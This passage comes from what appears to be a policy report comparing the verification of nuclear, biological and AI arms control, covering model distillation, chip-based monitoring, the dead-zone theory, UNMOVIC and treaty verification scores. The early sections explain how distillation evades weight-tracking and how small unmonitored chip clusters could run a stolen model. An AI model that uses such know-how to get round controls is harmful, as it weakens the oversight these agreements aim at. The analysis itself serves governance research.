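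Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its records are good evidence of the traffic but weaker evidence of how much the rival models improved. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory in September 2026, which named six Chinese firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

None of the methods for tracking weights would detect this. The original file stays where it is, and the data that leave are the answers customers pay for. The new model has its own weights, which need not resemble the old ones. Zhu and colleagues' tests count a distilled model as independent if it started from different random numbers, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can detect distillation.

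The training involved can also be small. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would amount to about 1.5 × 10^11 tokens. Training an existing trillion-weight model on all of them would take

*6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^11 = 9 × 10^23 FLOP*

That is less than 1% of the compute for the original training run in the earlier example, and 35,000 H100s could do it in about 18 hours. The run would exceed the draft treaty's limit for fine-tuning but none of the thresholds in current European or Californian law. The student model would probably still lack some of its teacher's abilities. Anthropic says that a teacher's safeguards against misuse do not carry over to the student.

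Blocking distillation at the source is difficult because it looks like ordinary use. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market where middlemen sell access to American models to students, programmers and companies in China, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Some also sell records of the conversations to AI developers. Uren thinks the temporary American export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, lifted in June 2026, probably would have stopped distillation, but only by stopping nearly everyone from using the models. The alternative is to track all the outputs of all large models, which Harack and colleagues consider "probably infeasible". They suggest that negotiators assume distillation will happen and adjust the rules as capabilities spread.

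### What the chips still limit

A file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, and running a large model for many people takes a lot of hardware. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the terabyte model needs at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10^12 operations in total. At the 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second assumed for training, one chip could contribute at most 200 tokens a second. The busy data centre's 2.5 × 10^11 tokens a day would therefore require about 14,500 chips.

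A government that stole a model would need a large cluster to use it across its economy or armed forces, or to run huge numbers of AI agents, and chip inspectors would have a fair chance of finding that cluster. Inspectors could therefore limit how many copies run at once even if they lost track of the model itself. This is the best reply to the claim that copying makes control hopeless, and it matters if the main danger comes from such large-scale use.

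The reply is much weaker for small-scale misuse. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to run the terabyte model, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave that many chips unmonitored. They could produce at most about 3,200 tokens a second, too few for a national service but plenty for a small team planning a cyberattack. Hardware checks don't work at all for smaller models. The compressed model that Bin Adil and Aamir tested has seven billion weights and takes up 4.4 GB, so it fits on an ordinary laptop.

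As training requires less compute, more capable models will move into this range. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, and developers reduce the number of weights and the amount of data by the same factor, the number of weights needed falls by a factor of about 1.7 a year. After four years, a model as capable as the terabyte one would take up about 110 GB and run on two H100s. This estimate is rough because developers may use the gain in other ways, but a limit of 16 chips would by then offer almost no protection against anyone who had obtained such a model.

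## How the objects compare

The ease of copying weights is one difference between these objects. The others are easier to see with the answers to the six questions side by side.

| Object | Can it be counted? | How much matters? | Can it be copied or regrown? | How fast can it be turned to harm? | Does forbidden use look different? | What else does an inspection reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
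| Fissile material | Yes, but less accurately in liquids and powders | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | No | Days to weeks if pure, months if low-enriched | Only at a late stage | Little beyond the nuclear programme |
| Pathogens | Vials yes, organisms no | Possibly a single cell | Yes, within hours | Days to grow a stock, longer to make a weapon | Rarely | Defence research and trade secrets |
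| Biological equipment | Yes | No agreed amount | No, but more is on sale | Quickly, given skilled staff | Rarely | Production methods |
| DNA synthesis orders | Yes, one by one | No agreed amount | Yes, both the sequence and the DNA | Depends on the buyer's skill | Sometimes, if the sequence is a known danger | Customers' research plans |
| AI chips | Yes, by serial number | Tens of thousands for the largest models | No | At once, with different software | No | Customers and military uses |
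| Training runs | Yes, if the records are complete | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in current rules and proposals | Yes, with the code, data and chips | Hours to months | Training differs from inference, but banned training looks like permitted training | Methods, data and plans |
| Model weights | Files yes, copies no | One copy | Yes, within hours | As soon as someone loads them | No | The model itself, unless inspectors see only hashes |

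The row on synthesis orders is the least certain, because an order shows only that someone bought DNA, and any harm depends on what the buyer can do with it. The table also omits algorithms and training data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats these two and compute as the main sources of AI progress, and argues that a lasting halt would have to cover all three.

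### Where the main divide runs

In counting, amounts and copying, AI chips largely resemble fissile material, and model weights largely resemble genetic sequences. Chips, like plutonium, come from a few large plants, and a missing one leaves a gap in the accounts. Weights, like a genetic sequence, are a file that anyone with access can duplicate. Outsiders also struggle to tell which file a company is using. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary access were generally not enough to verify that the model a provider had evaluated was the one it was serving.

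Model weights and genetic sequences differ greatly in size. At two bits per nucleotide, a viral genome of 30,000 nucleotides fits into 7.5 kilobytes, so a one-terabyte model is about 130 million times larger. Limits on outgoing data could delay stealing the model by months but would hardly slow stealing the genome. Researchers also share many pathogen genomes openly, while the leading AI companies keep their best weights secret.

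When inspectors want to know what an owner is doing with its chips, the chips are more like fermenters than plutonium. A plant that enriches uranium to 60% leaves evidence in the uranium, but a chip is the same after a banned training run as before it.

Like AI, biology combines things that inspectors can count with things they can't, since fermenters have to be manufactured one at a time while bacteria multiply by themselves. Training runs fit neither group because they are events, more like the operation of an enrichment plant than the uranium in it. Baker finds no obvious precedent in nuclear arms control for checking software or the hardware that runs it.

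Unlike inspections of the other objects in the table, inspecting fissile material reveals little about other activities, which explains much of the history of arms control.

### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe examine which technologies make the trade-off between detection and disclosure most severe. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses the other side could exploit. Vaynman and Andrew Coe had earlier argued that arms control is rare because of this trade-off, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) recounts.

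One of its two variables is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It has four components: the technology's physical properties, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how quickly an owner could convert a civilian version to military use. An agreement needs more monitoring as distinguishability falls.

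The other variable is integration, which depends on how many uses a technology has in the armed forces and the economy, and on how cheaply users can add more of it. High integration makes inspections riskier because an inspector may learn about things the agreement doesn't cover, such as other equipment that relies on the same technology or stands in the same building.

Each variable can be high or low, which gives four predictions.

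| Technology | Predicted obstacle | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, little integrated | Few obstacles | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Indistinguishable, little integrated | Detection: inspections must be intrusive, but states can tolerate them | 6 | Nuclear technology |
| Distinguishable, highly integrated | Disclosure: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections | 16 | Warships |
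| Indistinguishable, highly integrated | Both, in a "dead zone" for arms control | 5 | Biotechnology since 1953 |

To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the Industrial Revolution. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 episodes. For each episode, they rated both variables, looked for attempts at agreement, and read negotiating records for signs that detection or disclosure had been the problem. They don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

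The results mostly fit. In eight of the 16 episodes with distinguishable but widely used technology, states reached agreements that they checked only through their own intelligence gathering. Where states allowed inspectors in, they limited where they could go. The Korean armistice, for example, let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry. In the dead zone, almost every attempt at agreement failed.

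Five cases are too few to prove much, and "high" and "low" are matters of judgement. The best evidence comes from technologies that changed category while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the Americans and the Soviets discussed freezing their numbers of ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open sites. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

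Satellites moved in the opposite direction. The early ones had few uses, and intelligence analysts could usually tell what they were for. By the late 1970s armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also destroy it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. During the first, the Soviets wanted the list of banned weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, so hostility alone can't explain why the anti-satellite talks failed.

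### Why states let inspectors into nuclear plants

Military nuclear technology is hard to tell from civilian nuclear technology. The same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb, and a weapons programme can look peaceful until its last stages. In a 1963 estimate, US intelligence analysts called the early stages of the plutonium route to a weapon "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". American officials concluded that they could often locate a foreign nuclear plant by themselves but would need inspectors to find out what happened inside.

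States accepted those inspectors because nuclear technology is isolated. It produces electricity, explosives and radioisotopes, usually at separate sites, and an inspector who sees all of a reactor learns very little about tanks, aircraft or the rest of industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they worried only about nuclear secrets. President Lyndon Johnson offered to put America's peaceful nuclear plants under inspection to calm fears of industrial espionage. Inspections also gave the Soviet Union less reason to attack West Germany, by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

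Isolation limits the kinds of secrets that leak, but the leak can still be very damaging, and a state that expects an attack may find even nuclear inspections too revealing. Vaynman and Volpe consider the risk manageable, but they accept that inspection data could help an enemy plan attacks on nuclear sites. Iran has made almost exactly this objection since the 2025 bombing.

### Biotechnology in the dead zone

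Before 1953, biotechnology was as isolated as nuclear technology is now. Small, secret units handled biological weapons, and the civilian industry was young. The discovery of DNA's structure that year laid the foundation for this to change, and in 1973 scientists developed a practical way to alter the genes of living organisms. By 2000, American regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. Inspectors would have needed deep access to distinguish weapons work from medicine, but such access could now expose the secrets of a large and competitive industry. In an essay in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), Volpe argues that the combination of these problems explains why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system.

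The dates don't fit this explanation perfectly. The convention opened for signature in 1972, a year before the breakthrough in genetic engineering. Its drafters may have foreseen the industry's growth, but a more immediate reason to leave out inspections was that the Soviet Union would have found them unacceptably intrusive. The explanation better fits the protocol that failed in 2001, because by then biotechnology companies had many secrets to protect and opposed inspections.

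Chemicals are a harder case for the theory. They receive the same ratings as modern biotechnology: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe explain that by the 1990s the chemical industry was mature, already heavily regulated, and had relatively few secrets that would help a competitor, so governments could persuade companies to accept inspections. This explanation is plausible, but the theory's two variables did not predict the outcome. Vaynman and Volpe had to study the negotiations to learn whether military or civilian integration mattered more.

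The chemical example may also make inspection look easier than it is. The convention lets one member demand a search of a suspect site in another, but Baker and colleagues note that no such "challenge inspection" has taken place. States have therefore accepted these searches only in principle. AI companies today are more like the biotechnology firms of the 1990s than the chemical makers, because their most valuable methods are recent and secret.

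### The prediction for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. They also expect governments to refuse to let rivals inspect AI, because so many other systems will rely on it. Volpe's 2024 essay also puts foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, in the dead zone.

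None of the 29 episodes is about AI, however. The inclusion rules admit weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but exclude components such as microprocessors and the means of production. An appendix gives some excluded technologies a "quick coding", which rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as low in distinguishability and high in integration. Since no treaty limits either, adding them would appear to strengthen the theory. The researchers leave them out because states have had little reason to restrict such things, so including them would exaggerate the effect of technology. This caution is sensible, but for the same reason, the lack of a treaty on chips is almost no evidence of whether inspectors could verify one.

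An agreement also need not cover all of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that general limits on AI would probably fail, but argues that a ban on developing superintelligence could succeed. Developing superintelligence would require the largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian work. Nobody would yet depend on superintelligence, so integration would be low. Governments could reduce the remaining risk by keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

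The argument about integration is good, but the one about distinguishability is weaker. Companies also use the largest data centres to train ordinary commercial models, and an inspector could not easily tell an advanced chatbot from an early superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that its case would weaken if developers could train models across many sites or with much less compute. Both are already happening to some extent.

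Drones show how an agreement on a narrow part of a technology can become outdated. In 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of drones and missiles that could carry 500 kg for 300 km. Drones of that size were easy to recognise without inspectors. But smaller ones took over the market, and by 2012 the rule applied to only 7% of drone systems, according to Volpe's essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A compute threshold could similarly miss more training runs as training becomes more efficient.

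Harack and colleagues nearly agree with the dead-zone theory about AI-enabled weapons. They forecast that verification would be "very limited" now and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are more optimistic about data centres, where the hardware stays in one place. The theory's prediction is therefore strongest for AI in weapons and much less secure for limits on large training runs.

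### Verifying compliance without seeing the secrets

The trade-off between detection and disclosure depends on the assumption that inspectors who can detect more will also learn more. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) questions whether this holds for AI. Human inspectors notice things they were not sent to find and can remember them. A program can do only what its code specifies, and both sides can read the code before it runs, so it could report only on compliance.

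The program can also protect the inspectors' information. A test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a developer who knew the questions in advance could train the model to pass. Privacy-preserving computation would let the inspectors run the test without revealing it to the developer or seeing the model themselves.

Such a report could be very small. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a one-terabyte model. If governments could trust the system, high integration would no longer make inspections so dangerous. Inspecting data centres would then present roughly the same obstacle as inspecting nuclear plants, which states have overcome.

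That trust doesn't exist yet. Harack thinks today's confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined great power. Ammann and Dalrymple, who also advocate technical checks, likewise say in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that current AI technology provides no trustworthy way to verify and protect privacy at the same time. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would be ideal. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using such proofs "if and when they become viable", and relying until then on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring.

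Warhead inspections pose a similar problem, because the inspector wants to know that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead and the owner wants to hide its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an experiment that compared neutron measurements of a test object with those of a trusted reference. The method could distinguish a fake made of depleted uranium from highly enriched uranium with high confidence, without revealing other details about the isotopes. It used analogue circuits because nobody can fully inspect a modern digital chip for hidden functions. Other researchers have proposed using well-understood computers from the 1980s for the same reason.

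AI inspectors can't avoid modern chips as easily as warhead inspectors can, because repeating part of a large training run requires them. Research on warhead verification also suggests that it can take a long time for a method developed in a laboratory to be used under a treaty. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement.

Even a perfect privacy-preserving check would work only on computers that inspectors knew about. Cankaya and colleagues say that preventing undeclared computing is outside the scope of their network device. To search for a hidden data centre, inspectors would need intelligence or access to buildings, possibly including military bases, and encryption can't hide what inspectors see inside.

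The program also has to be given a question with a clear answer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms control normally relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, whereas research into how AI models work internally has not produced evidence that all experts would accept. Privacy-preserving computation could protect a model during a safety test, but the result would still be unreliable if the test was poor.

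### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Even small reports can reveal important secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology. A cluster is a visible industrial site, but it may serve companies, researchers, spies and soldiers at once.

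A series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. A rival could also store all of this information until it had better AI to analyse it.

Daley warns mainly that solving one of these problems can worsen another. Better analysis helps inspectors detect cheating, but it also helps them discover secrets. The inspected state therefore provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the inspected state's fear of spying. A more powerful monitoring system can therefore reduce the number of agreements that both governments would accept.

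To slow this cycle, Daley proposes "filterability". Engineers would measure what each monitoring channel reveals beyond compliance, including what someone could learn by querying it repeatedly or combining it with other data. The inspected state could then check what the inspectors had collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

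The cycle is plausible, though Daley doesn't measure how strong it is, and nuclear history shows that it isn't inevitable. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA asked for much more access, and well over a hundred states agreed. Daley's warning is more relevant to the United States and China, because they would be opening their sites at least partly to each other rather than only to an international agency.

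### Three inspections or seven

No measurement can settle how much verification is enough. Daley gives the example of the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections.

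Suppose, for illustration, that 50 suspicious tremors occur each year, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits a year would give them a 6% chance of finding that year's test, and seven would give them a 14% chance. Over five years, the chances of finding at least one test would rise to 27% and 53%. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites. The difference between three and seven visits mattered, but neither government could use seismology to decide whether a 27% chance of catching a cheat was enough.

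Political opponents of the nuclear test ban could also exploit real technical doubts. A country might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. The effect was genuine, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other evidence a cheat would leave. Opponents assumed the best conditions for cheating and said that any remaining possibility was unacceptable. Supporters stressed the difficulty of the method and the consequences of being caught.

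For AI, the answer will depend heavily on what governments think they could gain by cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* uses a simple game to make a related point. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone is worth 2, racing together is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth nothing. If *p* is the probability that the other side is complying, restraint is the better choice when

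*10p > 2p + (1 − p)*

or when *p* is more than about 11%. On these numbers, even weak verification could be enough. If a government thinks that racing alone is worth 9, it needs to be more than 50% sure. At 10 or above, no amount of assurance would make restraint the better choice in this simple game, which leaves out any later punishment. Daley likewise doubts that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would agree to be monitored. The same inspection system could therefore be more than adequate for one government and useless to another.

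Governments can still reduce the technical part of the dispute by testing methods together before they negotiate. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants a much faster version for AI, with short cycles that the participants can revise. As training becomes more efficient, a method that reliably detects today's largest runs may soon miss the runs that matter.

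## Whether one body could verify all three

Governments have proposed general-purpose verification bodies since 1945. Dorn (1990), in *The Case for a United Nations Verification Agency*, lists 28 official proposals made by 1989, many only a few lines or paragraphs long. One led to the IAEA, which inspects a single kind of material. None dealt with AI, but the arguments about them also apply to a body that would check nuclear material, biology and AI together.

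### Three kinds of common body

Such a body could take three forms. A single inspectorate would use the same inspectors and one method, such as the material balance, in all three fields. An umbrella organisation would have one head and one budget, but separate nuclear, biological and AI departments with their own methods. Under a shared-services arrangement, the agencies would stay separate but share satellite-image analysts, procurement records, secure data systems and reporting standards.

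Dorn proposed an umbrella organisation under the UN that would have opened a new division for each treaty. Many staff would have worked across divisions. Each treaty's members could still have decided whether a state was complying.

The differences between the objects do not affect these arrangements equally.

| Difference | Single inspectorate | Umbrella organisation | Shared services |
|---|---|---|---|
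| Inspectors can count plutonium and chips, but not microbes or copies of a file | Ruled out | Costly: each department needs its own laboratories and specialists | Unaffected |
| The amount that matters ranges from one cell to tens of thousands of chips | Ruled out: no accounting can detect the loss of one cell | Costly: some findings would be much weaker than others | Unaffected, if reports state how certain they are |
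| Microbes and files multiply, while plutonium and chips don't | Ruled out | Unaffected | Costly: a thief could copy a shared data store unnoticed |
| Harm can follow within hours or take up to a year | Costly: one schedule would have to suit the fastest case | Costly: departments would work at different speeds | Costly for training runs, which satellites would reveal too late |
| Enriched uranium reveals its purpose better than microbes or chips do | Ruled out: inspectors need different kinds of evidence | Unaffected, and mixed teams may help | Unaffected, and pooled records may help |
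| Biological and AI inspections expose more unrelated secrets than nuclear ones | Costly: one inspector could learn all of a state's secrets | Costly: departments need barriers between them | Costly for data, unaffected for satellite images |

A single inspectorate would fail mainly because a material balance can't reveal a regrown culture or a copied file. Inspectors could use the same IAEA sampling formula to decide how many plutonium cans, servers or stretches of a training run to test, but the tests themselves would differ. They would need a neutron detector for the cans, a timed calculation for the servers and a trusted data centre for the training run, while at a vaccine plant the best test may be an interview.

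Nothing in the table rules out an umbrella organisation, but some of its findings would be much stronger than others. The IAEA can sometimes conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but a biological department could almost never conclude the same about a state's pathogens. If both findings came from one organisation, governments might trust the biological one too much or the nuclear one too little.

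Shared services are the best option, except for data handling. A central store of pathogen sequences, chip locations and training records would be a target for any intelligence agency, and one break-in would expose secrets from all three domains. The verification agencies could avoid this by sharing equipment and security rules but keeping separate databases.

Forbidden use is hard to recognise, which is an argument for closer cooperation. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on genetic sequences. AI specialists can establish that the run took place and how large it was, and biologists can judge whether the data were dangerous. If they work for separate agencies that don't share information, both may classify the run as harmless.

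### The proposals for a permanent UNMOVIC

Iraq is where the UN came closest to having an umbrella organisation for verification. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect biological, chemical and missile programmes, while the IAEA handled the nuclear one. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in 1999. Its inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003, found no evidence of revived weapons programmes, and left just before the US-led invasion. The United States did not let them return, which raised the question of what to do with their skills.

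Findlay (2004), in *Preserving UNMOVIC*, considered placing them in the UN's disarmament department, a new organisation, or UNMOVIC with a wider mandate, and preferred to keep UNMOVIC. Rosenberg (2004), in *Enforcing WMD Treaties*, also wanted a permanent commission, and reported that France and Sweden, later joined by Britain, were promoting the idea behind the scenes. Cleminson (2007), in *International Verification of WMD Proliferation*, reported that the European Union, the Canadian government and the German parliament all favoured preserving UNMOVIC's expertise in some form.

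Most of these plans left nuclear inspections to the IAEA and chemical ones to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The permanent body would have specialised in biological weapons and missiles, which had no inspectorate, and kept enough nuclear and chemical knowledge to work with the other agencies. It would have carried out inspections for the Security Council, briefed Council members, and visited states that wanted to dispel suspicions about them.

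Taylor (2004), a former UNSCOM chief inspector, went further in *Building on the Experience* and argued for putting all the disciplines under one head in special cases like Iraq, where Taylor had seen parallel and sometimes competing hierarchies. But Taylor thought it would be a mistake to treat such a body as a substitute for the inspection protocol that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks.

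Estimates of the size varied widely. Rosenberg suggested 30 to 35 inspectors and technical experts and fewer than 20 support staff. Cleminson, who sat on UNMOVIC's advisory board, proposed a core staff of 276. The Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, also by Findlay, put UNMOVIC's budget at about $12 million a year when it had 60 headquarters staff and no inspections under way. At that rate of roughly $200,000 per person, Rosenberg's body would have cost about $10 million a year and Cleminson's about $55 million, before any inspections. By comparison, Cleminson estimates that the American-led search for Iraqi weapons after the invasion cost almost $1 billion in 18 months.

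The case for combining disciplines drew on UNMOVIC's practice. UNMOVIC had created mixed teams to avoid "stove-piping", in which specialists in each kind of weapon keep their information to themselves and miss connections. These teams carried out 146 of its 731 inspections, at places such as munitions depots, warehouses and import agencies, where inspectors didn't know what they would find. Rosenberg writes that mixed teams sometimes made unexpected discoveries. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Iraq no longer had large programmes to find and nobody compared the mixed teams with specialist ones at similar sites.

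A permanent body also faced serious objections. It needed a new Security Council resolution, which the United States could veto. Findlay warned that if the body joined the UN Secretariat, governments that feared inspections or had other priorities could cut its budget. UNMOVIC had avoided this risk because Iraqi oil revenue paid for it. The IAEA might also have hesitated to share weapon-related secrets with a UN department unused to protecting them.

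Butler (2007), in *Don’t Kick the Inspectors Out of the UN*, expected opponents to say that no UN finding would have stopped the invasion of Iraq. Butler, who had led UNSCOM, replied that the invasion showed why the world needed a standing body. This reply is only half convincing, because the American and British governments went to war even though the UN inspectors had found no evidence of revived weapons programmes, and they could have ignored a permanent body too.

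### The Blix Commission's recommendation

Hans Blix, who had led UNMOVIC during its inspections, later chaired an independent commission on weapons of mass destruction for the Swedish government. Its report, *Weapons of Terror* (2006), rejected a general inspectorate because it "would hardly be practical" to duplicate the work of the IAEA and the OPCW. It recommended a small technical unit under the Security Council to advise the Council and assemble inspection teams from a list of trained experts when needed. It also proposed a specialist unit modelled on UNMOVIC to help the UN Secretary-General investigate unusual outbreaks of disease and alleged biological attacks.

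The commission used Korea as an example. If a settlement banned all weapons of mass destruction on the peninsula, the IAEA would inspect the nuclear sites and the OPCW the chemical ones. The new unit would handle only biology and missiles.

Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, proposes a similar division in an essay for SIPRI. A permanent body would look for weapons and weapon production, without repeating the IAEA's checks on nuclear material. Ekéus recalls that the Security Council had political reasons for not giving the IAEA some powers in Iraq. The agency's governing bodies were poorly suited to running coercive inspections, and the work could expose inspectors to bomb designs. The Council also wanted its own commission to decide which undeclared sites to search, since those searches affected Iraq's sovereignty. So even the nuclear work in Iraq, which involved a single kind of material,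 was split between two institutions.

An essay from the Acronym Institute suggested a still smaller version, a technical unit to give the new Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, independent biological expertise.

### Why UNMOVIC closed

On 29 June 2007 the Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records the reasons. The United States and Britain, which sponsored the resolution, said they had taken all appropriate steps to deal with Iraq's known banned weapons. Iraq's elected government had asked for the closure and wanted the remaining money for development.

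UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council that his staff did not know the whereabouts of most of 7,900 pieces of dual-use equipment. He said the Council had to decide whether to accept the "residue of uncertainty". Russia abstained because UNMOVIC had not certified that Iraq was disarmed. Indonesia hoped that the UN would keep the inspectors' expertise, but the resolution only encouraged member states to maintain similar expertise.

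The US Mission to the UN's diplomatic cable *Security Council Votes to Terminate Unmovic* (2007) reports that, by the time of the vote, Council members had agreed for at least two years that UNMOVIC had no further role in Iraq, while Perricos lobbied to keep it open. The Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* (2007) notes that the closure left no international inspections of Iraqi missiles or biological weapons. UNMOVIC officially closed on 29 February 2008, according to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2008).

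UNMOVIC closed because its mandate and funding depended on Iraq, and because a permanent member of the Council did not want it to continue. None of the speakers argued that its biological, chemical and missile teams had worked badly together. Designers of future inspection bodies can therefore learn more from the closure about funding and vetoes than about whether to combine disciplines.

### Evidence from other treaties

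Two studies from Uppsala University cover many more agreements. Both came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026 and use the same database.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International organisations supplied the inspectors for 47.4% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties, but for 4.9% in treaties between two states, where the parties' own inspectors handled 95%. The researchers explain that two states can easily inspect each other but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. International organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensor networks, eight to nine times as often as states' own inspectors did.

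Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs a purpose-built inspectorate, and they oppose giving the IAEA extra duties. The new organisation would work with industry much as the OPCW does. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, as the nuclear test-ban organisation does, and would use data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and follow up anomalies at others.

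The data support only part of this. The percentages match 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, so the tenfold ratio depends on a few cases. Slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms apparently relied on states' own inspectors. The 47.4% also seems to include both organisations created by a treaty and existing ones that a treaty used, so it can't show that a new AI inspectorate would do better than the IAEA. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the same data would favour mutual inspections.

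The practical arguments for a separate inspectorate are better. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Twenty engineers at the bottom of that range would cost $10 million a year, nearly as much as all of UNMOVIC in the mid-2000s. An umbrella organisation that paid them this much would have trouble justifying paying its nuclear chemists a fifth as much. AI inspectors would also have to revise their procedures continually, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the OPCW can still largely use its procedures from 1997.

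The researchers also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because states hesitate to accuse a violator with a powerful protector. But across a large data centre, sensors such as Kimpson's power probes would raise many false alarms, so inspectors would need a much higher threshold for triggering an inspection. Automatic inspections also would not guarantee a response to what they found. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the IAEA and the OPCW depend largely on the Security Council and individual governments for enforcement. After the OPCW found Syria in violation in 2021, its members suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the Council. The United States and China could also use their vetoes there to protect their own AI programmes.

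### Whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification

*Trust but Quantify*, published by Wan, Miars and colleagues in September 2026, scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. It gave the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access, followed by automatic triggers for inspections and coverage of different phases of a weapon's life. It gave less weight to inspectors' independence and provisions for satellites and other national technical means.

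Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I, on US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START, its successor | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
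| Seabed Treaty, on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

The Open Skies Treaty scored above the average for high-risk agreements, although it doesn't limit any weapons. That average must therefore be below 36.47, and the low-risk average below 22.5. The Biological Weapons Convention would fall well within the low-risk group, despite the danger of the weapons it bans.

Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics more than to the danger of the weapons. They argue that Washington and Moscow got strong verification because both had the incentive and the ability to demand it. This explains the first three scores well, but not the fourth, because only Iran had to accept limits on its nuclear programme and inspections of it under the 2015 deal, and sanctions gave it a different reason to agree.

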